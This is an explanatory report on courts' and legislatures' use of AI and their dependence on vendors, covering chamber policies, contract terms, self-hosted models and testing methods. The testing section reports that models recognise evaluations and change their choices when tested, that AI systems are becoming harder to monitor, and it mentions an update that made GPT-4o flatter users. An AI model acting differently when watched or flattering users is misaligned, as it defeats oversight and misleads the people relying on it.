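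None of the six rules is known to include a provision for keeping a court working if its vendor raises prices, leaves the market or falls under sanctions. The EU's law could make losing a vendor more likely in the short term, because a small vendor might stop selling to European courts to avoid the cost of complying. Approved lists could also delay a replacement. If New York's courts relied only on Copilot and lost it, their judges could not lawfully switch to another chatbot until the technology division approved it.

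## What legislative rules on AI require

New York's court system can tell its judges which AI programs to use, but a legislature has much less control over its members. Each member of the US Congress hires staff, runs an office and answers to voters for what it produces. Administrators mostly just decide which software is safe to use. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told Tews that the chambers' IT departments do not want to tell offices exactly how to use AI, because they want members to set limits for their own staff. Some offices have fully adopted AI and others have banned it.

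Administrators have a good reason not to tell members how to write their speeches. The House's Chief Administrative Officer is nonpartisan, and giving such instructions would soon mean making political decisions. However, Copilot's filter on political requests already limits what House staff can write with it, regardless of who chose the setting.

Members also buy software outside the official package. Microsoft 365 is the House's standard office suite, yet POPVOX found about $122,000 in House payments for Google's workplace and cloud services between January 2025 and March 2026.

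### The House policy

The House's AI policy took effect on August 28, 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, and the Committee on House Administration announced it that September in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). Any House employee can propose a tool. The Chief Administrative Officer's staff check its cybersecurity, discuss the request with the House's AI specialists and make a recommendation. The committee then approves the tool for defined uses, so approval for summarising public reports need not cover letters to constituents.

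In January 2025 the House also added AI to the rules it adopts for each two-year Congress. The provision, which Harris quotes in *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, directs House officers to keep bringing AI into the chamber's work, including drafting and comparing bills. Under the provision, the policy's guardrails will guide members and institutional offices "if they choose" to use the technology. Members can therefore avoid AI, but the wording does not exempt those who use it from the policy.

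The Washington Post, which obtained internal policies from both chambers, reported in August 2026 that the House forbids staff to put sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot. Staff also may not generate deepfakes, use AI to make personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation.

The rule on legislation allows a chatbot to help write a bill as long as a person makes the final edits. This should stop an office from filing text that nobody has read. But an aide might satisfy the rule by correcting one comma and leave a misleading definition from the first draft in place. Light editing is also enough to avoid California's rule on disclosing AI in court documents.

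The rule on constituents is clearer but awkward to follow. An aide can ask the chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent whose veterans' benefits are late, but cannot identify the constituent. Removing the name may not be enough to conceal the person's identity if the letter describes an unusual illness in a small town.

### The Senate's two tiers

In October 2025 the Senate adopted a framework that sorts AI tools by the data staff may use with them, according to FedScoop. Tier 1 is for non-sensitive data and Tier 2 for official Senate data. Since 2023 the Senate had allowed a few chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 the office of the Sergeant at Arms, which runs the chamber's computing, gave the first Tier 2 approvals to Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but not to Claude.

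Under the older rule, an aide could ask a chatbot to explain a published law. With a Tier 2 tool, the aide can presumably also paste in the senator's unpublished amendment and ask the tool to improve it. The memo that 404 Media published recommends Copilot for drafting and editing documents and for preparing talking points. It refers staff to the Senate's AI policy and their own offices' rules, but does not itself tell them to check the results.

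Every Senate employee gets Copilot and a choice of Gemini or ChatGPT for free, so an office could have some aides choose Gemini and others ChatGPT, then compare answers from all three chatbots at no cost. If every aide chose ChatGPT, the office would have two chatbots but less variety than it seems, because Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models. Free licences also make it harder for other companies to compete, since an office would have to pay for their chatbots when its staff already have free ones.

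### Rules that staff do not know

Neither chamber has published its full AI policy. Wilson told FedScoop that there is no public list of approved tools or of the requirements for approval, which makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable. The Committee on House Administration did require the House's officers and Congress's support agencies to disclose how they used AI. Its final report for 2024 describes a specific use at the Smithsonian, studying bird calls, but lists only "Varied Member, Committee, and Leadership Use Cases" for the people who write laws.

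Staff can consult non-public internal guidance, but most of those the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide said his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and "just had a free-for-all". The Post spoke to only about two dozen lawmakers and aides, too few to show how widespread this uncertainty is. Still, Wilson testified in March 2026 that staff in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill were unsure what the rules permitted.

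In theory, House staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, be fired or even be imprisoned. Nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone, though there may have been some, since the Chief Administrative Officer's spokesperson would not comment on possible cases. Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and nobody seems to impose the severe penalties, so aides have little reason to fear them.

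Individual offices can set better rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, requires her staff to take AI training and subjects them to unannounced checks. They can use AI to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Slotkin told the Post that she did not want "absolute schlock" in her memos, but did not want to ban the newest tools either.

POPVOX Foundation offers a template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, to offices that have not yet written their own rules. The table compares it with Slotkin's policy and the House's guidance.

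| Subject | House guidance | POPVOX Foundation's template | Slotkin's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | AI may not finalise legislation | A person makes final editorial decisions on public content | AI may not generate final speeches or public remarks |
| Constituents' personal data | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Unpublished bills | AI may help write them | Staff may not enter them | No rule reported |
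| Training | Available from Microsoft for Copilot | Strongly encouraged | Required |
| Finding violations | Mostly left to staff | Staff must report suspected misuse | Spot checks |

The template's ban on entering unpublished bills would protect a member's negotiating position from a vendor, but it would also rule out some of the most useful drafting help. One Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Under the template, he could use it to ask about existing law but could not enter the text of his amendments.

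Spot checks are better at finding habits than single lapses. Suppose an aide breaks the rules in one document out of 20, and the office inspects ten documents at random each month. The chance of finding at least one violation that month is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Over six months it rises to about 95%. These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the inspector can recognise a violation. The inspector may need to look at the aide's prompts to do so, because nobody can tell from a polished speech who wrote it.

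Strict offices also face competition from permissive ones. A Republican press secretary complained to the Post that her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with AI. She had recently caught her assistant violating the office's policy by using AI to write in the member's voice. If other members publish twice as much with a chatbot's help, a member who values careful writing may come under pressure to relax their office's rules.

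### State legislatures

The Post reports that many state legislatures have no AI rules, though it gives no count. Amber Hulse, the South Dakota senator who uses AI for research, speeches and bills, told the Post that she has started to notice when colleagues read speeches that AI has clearly written.

An office policy like Slotkin's would do little in a legislature like South Dakota's. Slotkin can inspect her aides' work, but Hulse has no full-time aides and would have to inspect her own. A rule for the whole chamber could require members to use approved tools or to keep constituents' details out of them. Somebody would still have to test the tools, and a legislature that cannot afford aides for its members may struggle to pay for the testing.

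In states with a central office of nonpartisan drafters, the office's lawyers can catch a chatbot's mistakes in a bill, but they are less likely to see the research that persuaded a legislator to propose it.

### Parliaments outside the United States

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. The guidelines are advisory, so each parliament decides whether to turn them into rules.

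Several parliaments use AI to find and sort information, not to write law. In late 2023, Estonia began piloting two AI assistants that help members of parliament search parliamentary databases for current laws, bills and amendments, according to Wilson (2025). Brazil's Senate invites the public to submit questions for hearings and uses AI to remove duplicates and group similar ones. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told Congress that the Senate received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024 (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026).

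These uses carry less risk than drafting, but they can still affect a legislature's work. Each hearing gets about 157 questions, so a senator may read only the groups and miss an unusual objection that the software put in the wrong group.

The European Parliament treats AI tools differently depending on the data involved. Its archive service uses Anthropic's Claude to help people search its historical documents. But in February 2026 Parliament's IT department switched off built-in AI features on lawmakers' work devices, because it could not guarantee the security of data those features sent to outside servers. Most of the archive is already public, so a leak from the search tool would do little harm, whereas a lawmaker's email could reveal a negotiating position.

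The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards AI-assisted lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a new office to build a system that would track the effects of laws and suggest changes. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Its Federal National Council has mainly advisory powers, so the system would chiefly serve the executive. If the system's model had a slant, elected legislators could do less to stop slanted laws than their counterparts in Washington or Brussels.

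No parliament had formally approved autonomous AI agents for internal use by spring 2026, according to POPVOX Foundation. An agent is software that carries out a whole task, such as watching for new filings and sending out alerts, without a person directing each step. Staff can get around such limits in their own time. Zack Florman, a communications director in the House, used a personal Gemini subscription to build The Capitol Wire, a website that monitors the House schedule, alerts staff to changes and summarises bills. A change to the model behind those summaries could change what staff in many offices read about a bill, and the people who approve AI tools for the House might never notice.

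### Model changes, filters, conflicts and exit

The known rules in Congress deal much more with staff than with vendors. House officials realised early that software can change after they approve it. In 2023 the Committee on House Administration found AI "already saturating operations within the House", because vendors were adding it to programs that staff already used. The committee began to watch software purchases more closely. In 2024 it met the House's suppliers of transcription and constituent-mail software to explain the new policy and ask what AI features they planned (Committee on House Administration, 2024).

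Asking vendors about their plans is useful, but it does not oblige them to announce a change or give the House time to test it. The House has promised to review its policy at least once a year, but developers release new models every few months. The Senate's memo and New York's list for its courts both approve products by name, not by model version.

No known rule in either chamber covers political filters. A member who thinks Copilot has wrongly refused a request can complain to administrators, but there is no published standard for what the software may block.

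The known rules also do not cover conflicts of interest. A ban on drafting with an affected company's product would be hard to apply because a broad AI bill affects every vendor on the approved list. The House could at least tell staff not to use a company's model on a bill or investigation aimed at that company.

A security rule can make a vendor hard to leave, as the House has already found. Its contracts keep each member's constituent records inside one of a few proprietary systems. Ken Ward, who leads the House's digital service, told the December 2025 hearing that this now limits innovation because other vendors cannot reach the data. The companies were following a framework that the House had required for decades to protect constituents, and Ward did not blame them. His office has proposed a data store, controlled by the House, that would let members share data with vendors they choose.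 Keeping AI work inside Copilot for security could create the same problem, because offices would build up prompts and files there.

Neither chamber is known to have a plan for losing an approved AI tool, and replacing it could be slow. Wilson told the same hearing that a one-year approval process is incompatible with a two-year election cycle. A new House member who needed a replacement might wait half a term.

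### Debate before the vote, but no appeal after it

People usually have more chances to find a mistake in a bill before it takes effect than they do with most rulings. When Luna's office filed a summary of an amendment with a chatbot's label still in it, people noticed while the amendment was only a proposal. People found the errors in Judge Neals's opinion after he had issued it.

Legislators can catch a bad draft in debate only if someone has read it. Noveck told the House hearing that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980.

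Nobody can appeal against a law as they could against a ruling. Legislators, unlike judges, need not give reasons that a higher court can examine. Someone harmed by a badly drafted law can argue that it is unconstitutional or should be interpreted differently, but cannot ask a court to set it aside because legislators misunderstood a chatbot's summary.

The usual remedy for a drafting error in a law is another law, which can take years. When Congress rewrote the tax code in 2017, it meant to let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of interior renovations immediately, but a drafting mistake made them spread the deduction over 39 years. People made this mistake without AI, and both parties knew about it within months, but Congress did not correct it until March 2020.

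## Ways to reduce dependence on one vendor

A court can avoid depending on an AI vendor by banning the use of AI in drafting. A ban is quick and cheap to adopt, and Ho and Martin accept that it can reduce immediate risks where a court has no secure system or has not trained its staff. It is harder to enforce, because clerks can open chatbots on their personal phones and Google often answers searches with AI-written overviews. Staff in a chambers that bans AI may still read AI-written text every day.

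Litigants will keep using AI whatever the court does. If a party relies on an AI search of a large set of documents, the judge needs to ask which search terms the model chose and which documents it left unread. Ho and Martin expect courts that have never experimented with these tools to be poorly equipped to ask such questions.

A ban also prevents research that a small chambers could not do by hand. Justice Breyer compiled a 43-page list of removal-protected offices to show how far the Supreme Court's ruling in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* might reach. His chambers had to search a code of more than 60,000 pages, which Ho and Martin presume took several days, while Stanford's STARA recovered 93% of the list in under an hour. A county judge who shares one research attorney usually can't spare staff for such a search, as a Supreme Court justice can, and may have to decide a case without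 knowing how far the ruling reaches.

That test measured research, so it provides little evidence about what courts would lose by banning AI from drafting. A court could allow AI searches and still require people to write every bench memo and order. This narrower ban would keep the benefit that Stanford measured and remove the influence of a ready-made draft, but the vendor would still affect which authorities the judge reads.

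### A court-controlled site for comparing models

Ho and Martin propose an AI "playground", a secure site where judges and clerks could put the same question to several companies' models. The judiciary would run the interface and log-ins and keep the records of each test. The models would stay in the cloud, under contracts the judiciary negotiated centrally. At first, users could consult only public records. They could inspect each model's sources and intermediate steps, and compare its answer with conventional research or with a case whose outcome they already knew.

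Stanford has built a site like this for its nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. It lightly modified LibreChat, an open-source chat interface, and launched the site without a dedicated AI team. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for the whole university. At $40,000 a month, that would be about $1 a person, but many probably use it rarely, and a judge who uploads whole trial records would cost much more. Courts would also have to pay for stronger security before they allowed confidential files.

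A shared interface makes switching cheaper, because staff keep the same screen and saved prompts when the court changes models. In the earlier invented example, the vendor could charge $50,000 a year, twice its rival's price, because switching was expensive. If a shared interface cut each person's relearning time from 20 hours to four, the vendor could charge at most $30,000.

The site would not protect a court against sanctions that bar every American developer from serving it, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. It would also give courts less bargaining power than one might expect. Ho and Martin favour buying for the whole judiciary at once, but note that the judiciary's spending could still be small compared with that of a mid-sized company with engineers.

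A legislature could run a similar site for its members, who would want assurance that the administrators could not read their prompts.

### What to put in the contract

Courts can address many of a vendor's powers in the contract. The table combines terms that Ho and Martin propose with advice on buying AI from NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025).

| Contract term | What it changes | Risk that remains |
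|---|---|---|
| No training on prompts or files | Keeps deliberations out of future models | The company may still store them |
| Zero retention | Leaves little for a litigant, hacker or prosecutor to obtain | Exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse |
| No profiling, and limited staff access | Stops the company from studying a judge's habits | The court can rarely verify it |
| Notice of material changes | Gives the court time to repeat its tests | The vendor may decide what is "material" |
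| A record of the model version | Links each draft to the model that wrote it | The old version may no longer exist |
| The same service for judges as for others | Forbids a tamer or slanted court version | A subtle breach is hard to detect |
| Export of data in a usable format | Saves files, prompts and templates | A commercial model stays with its developer |
| Help with leaving, then deletion | Makes a planned move easier | A bankrupt or sanctioned vendor may be unable to help |

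NCSC goes further than Ho and Martin on model changes. It advises courts to require notice of planned changes, test the new version, and reserve the right to refuse updates that nobody has properly vetted. It also suggests multi-year prices and "not to exceed" amounts, which would stop a vendor from offsetting a discount by raising its list price. NCSC says vendors should name their subcontractors and investors, which would help a court learn whose models a product uses. But its licensing checklist has no item on zero data retention or on giving judges the same service as other customers.

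The NCSC guide explains what a contract should achieve but does not provide the legal wording. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists public templates that courts could adapt. These include model clauses from the European Union and the Australian government, as well as a vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies.

Some of these promises are hard for a vendor to keep if it relies on another developer's model. Learned Hand, for example, cannot keep an old OpenAI model running after OpenAI retires it. A court that buys from such a vendor needs it to pass on the developer's notice promptly and to test a replacement before the old model is retired. Requiring notice only of "material" changes is also risky. OpenAI expected the effects of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to be subtle, and did not announce it. A safer clause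 would require notice of every change to the model, system prompt, search settings or routing, whatever effect the vendor expects.

The vendor's promise of identical service should cover how the model behaves and leave data protection to other clauses, because courts want stricter privacy terms than ordinary customers get. A court-run interface would send all requests through one account. This would make it harder for the vendor to single out a particular judge, although the prompts would often still reveal that they came from a court.

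The contract should also require the vendor to give much longer notice of termination than the customer has to. A purchasing handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on government buying, recommends a 60- to 90-day termination clause. That suits a customer who wants to leave, but 60 days' notice from a vendor would be little use to the House of Representatives, which often takes more than a year to approve a new tool.

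Strong contract terms take lawyers' time to negotiate and may raise the price, and there is little evidence on how well they work in practice. The Open Contracting Partnership itself warns that even the strictest contract guarantees nothing and that unrealistic demands can cause a negotiation to fail. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that a badly written contract can lock a government into one vendor for years or decades. A right of audit makes the promises about data more credible. For higher-risk systems in criminal justice, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends extending that right to independent experts.

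### Models that courts run themselves

A court can keep its own copy of an open-weight model and run the same version for years. The developer cannot change that copy, read the court's prompts or switch the model off. Two countries' justice systems are trying to build something similar.

In January 2025 an advisory panel to South Korea's chief justice recommended that the courts develop their own AI models to protect trial data, according to MLex's *Let's build own AI models for courts, South Korea panel advises* (2025). The courts began piloting a system in February 2026. When a judge types a question, it finds relevant precedents and statutes, summarises the main points and shows its sources. It runs on the judiciary's internal infrastructure and uses no commercial language model, according to Choi's *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026). Later versions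 are expected to summarise case files and check draft rulings for logical errors, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*.

The Korean courts still depend on a contractor. A group led by the telecommunications company KT is building the platform under a four-year contract worth 14.5 billion won (about $9.5 million). The Asia Business Daily's *KT Embarks on 14.5 Billion KRW "Supreme Court AI Platform" Project* reports that KT won the contract partly because of technology based on its own model, Mi:um 2.0. Without KT, the courts could perhaps keep running the finished system, but they would find it harder to improve.

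South Korea's sentencing project had no contractor and had spent nothing by September 2026, according to 최's *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (2026). The courts had budgeted 10.8 billion won that year for the sentencing and trial-support projects together, or about $7 million at the exchange rate in The Star's *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026). Ho and Martin write that South Korea spent more than $7 million on a model specialised for sentencing, but that figure may well be the budget for both projects. The trial-support project had spent none of its 2026 budget either, though it had spent about 4.5 billion won of its 2025 budget.

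Keeping AI inside the courts still leaves some privacy questions open. The trial-support plan involves preparing 7.24 million litigation records for AI search and training. According to Kim Dong-a, the member of parliament who obtained the budget figures, the court administration relied on a 2022 review of its electronic litigation system and did not do a separate privacy assessment. He argues that the courts' own rules required one.

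Germany's project is smaller and closer to research. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are developing a language model for the justice system with the universities of Munich and Cologne. Technical University of Munich's *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)* explains that court files contain personal data too sensitive to hand to outside companies, so the partners chose open-weight models that can run on the states' own computers. In a cooperation agreement released by North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, Landtag NRW, they promised a working prototype and a final report, with a trial planned for the first three quarters of 2026. Justice ministries fund the work, and if they also ran the finished system, judges would still need protection from the executive.

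A fixed copy of a model keeps whatever slants its developer trained into it, and if a whole country's judges use it, they all share its errors. The court has to add new statutes through search, because the model's knowledge stops at its training date. The model may also be less capable than the best commercial ones. Ho and Martin, citing the launch of the open-weight model Kimi K3, think that gap is closing but consider its future uncertain. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, so an American court that chose it would also have to consider which political topics the developer had trained it to avoid.

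NCSC strongly advises state courts not to build generative AI from scratch. It suggests buying a model and hosting it privately, or adding the court's own legal rules to a commercial product. Its guide does describe one success, a chatbot called EVA that answers staff questions about court procedure. The superior court in Orange County, California, built it because no suitable product existed at the time. Subject experts correct its source documents as part of their ordinary work, so upkeep is cheap. Darren Dang, the court's former finance and administration chief, says buying might now make more sense. EVA's job is also much easier than drafting rulings, and staff reach it through Microsoft Teams.

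For most courts, an open-weight model makes more sense as a backup than as the main tool. Staff could draft with a stronger commercial model and test the backup a few times a year. If the vendor left, they could keep working with the backup, though the drafts might be worse for a while.

### Working methods

Offices can adopt some protections without waiting for a new contract. The easiest is for judges to write down a provisional view before they read a draft. This takes a few minutes if the judge has already read the briefs, but much longer if the judge would otherwise have read only the memo. After 100 motions, a court could use these notes to count how often the judge's final ruling moved from the provisional view towards the draft. A high count wouldn't prove that the drafts misled the judge, since they may have been right, but the court would know which rulings to re-examine.

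Checking every source adds time, but South Korea's judiciary has automated the first step. In February 2026 it added a tool to its public website that confirms whether a case number exists, and it gave judges a guidebook with AI prompts for checking citations, The Star reports. The website tool catches an invented case with a made-up number, but not one cited under a real case's number. It would also have missed Judge Neals's false accounts of real cases, because someone had to read those cases to find the errors.

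Comparing two models' drafts shows where they disagree, but it doesn't reveal errors they share. It also means paying a second vendor and often sending it the same confidential file, so the comparison is best kept for work where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, an aide might need a second model, along with a lawyer from legislative counsel, when writing the definitions in a tax bill, but not when writing a tribute to a retiring teacher.

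A useful log records the prompt, the answer, the model version, the date and the name of the person who checked the result. If the model turns out to misread a statute, the court can use the log to find the affected orders. The court should keep the log on its own systems, because under a zero-retention contract the vendor will not have a copy. Since the log is a sensitive record of a judge's deliberations, the court also has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

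Staff also need to remain able to work without the tool. NCSC suggests that courts consider requiring annual disaster recovery tests in their contracts. On the day of the test, a chambers could also have staff prepare a memo without the tool, to see how dependent on it they have become.

### Testing a tool before buying it

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a paid pilot before full deployment. It advises governments not to name a particular platform or model in their requirements, so that rivals can compete, and to specify the outcome they want to buy, such as a 40% cut in documentation time. For rulings, that kind of target is risky on its own, because a tool could meet it by leading judges to check less. A court should also count serious errors.

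A small pilot can miss errors that matter. Suppose a court tests a tool on 50 motions and finds no serious mistakes. A tool that makes one in 5.8% of motions would still pass that test about one time in 20:

$$(1 - 0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05$$

A court would need to test a model on about 300 motions without finding a serious error to be 95% confident that the model's rate of serious errors is below 1%. The result would apply only to the version the court tested and the kinds of motion it included.

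Old cases make convenient tests because the court already knows how they ended. But if the ruling was in the model's training data or is in the database the tool searches, the tool may reproduce it. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing recent, unpublished rulings and cutting off the tool's access to the docket.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test seemed to affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed or by how much, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of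 the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic's audits were safety tests, and there is no evidence that models write better bench memos when they suspect they are being tested. But a court cannot assume that a model will treat old motions with invented party names exactly as it treats live work. The court should therefore keep checking a random sample of real drafts after it buys the tool, and repeat its original tests after every update.

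### One contested motion, step by step

Suppose a warehouse supervisor sues her employer for unpaid overtime. The company asks for summary judgment and argues that she was a manager with no right to overtime. In this invented case, the answer depends on whether she spent more than half her working time managing. A research attorney and a judge could handle the motion like this:

1. The attorney confirms that neither AI developer is a party to the case and that the court's contracts allow staff to upload the file.
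2. The attorney reads the briefs and the main evidence, then writes half a page with the issues, a tentative answer and the facts that would change it. The attorney saves this note before opening either tool.
3. The attorney gives two models from different developers the same file and the same prompt. The prompt asks for each side's best arguments with page references, and for any issue that the briefs overlook. It does not mention the tentative answer.
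4. The attorney lists the points on which the models differ and settles each one from the file. One model treats it as undisputed that the supervisor spent 60% of her time managing. The other cites her sworn statement that she packed boxes for most of the day. The attorney opens the statement and finds that the second model is right.
5. The attorney then checks the points on which the models agree. Both cite an appeal ruling that favours the company. The attorney reads it and sees that the judge in that case had heard the witnesses at a trial, whereas a judge deciding summary judgment may not choose between conflicting witnesses. The attorney also searches an ordinary legal database for contrary rulings and makes sure the memo answers every argument in the supervisor's brief.
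6. The judge reads the briefs and writes down a provisional view before reading the attorney's memo and the list of disagreements. The judge decides to deny the motion, because a trial has to settle how the supervisor spent her time.
7. The attorney drafts the order from the checked memo. A second person compares every quotation and factual statement with its source, and only the judge can release the order for filing. If the court issues tentative rulings, it tells both sides which tools it used, and they can challenge the draft at the hearing.
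8. The attorney saves the prompts, answers, model versions and checkers' names on the court's own system.

For a two-page request for more time, these steps would take longer than writing the order. For a motion with hundreds of pages of evidence, the models can save the attorney hours of searching, even with the checks. If one vendor suspends its service halfway through, the attorney can finish with the other model or write the memo by hand from the note in step 2.
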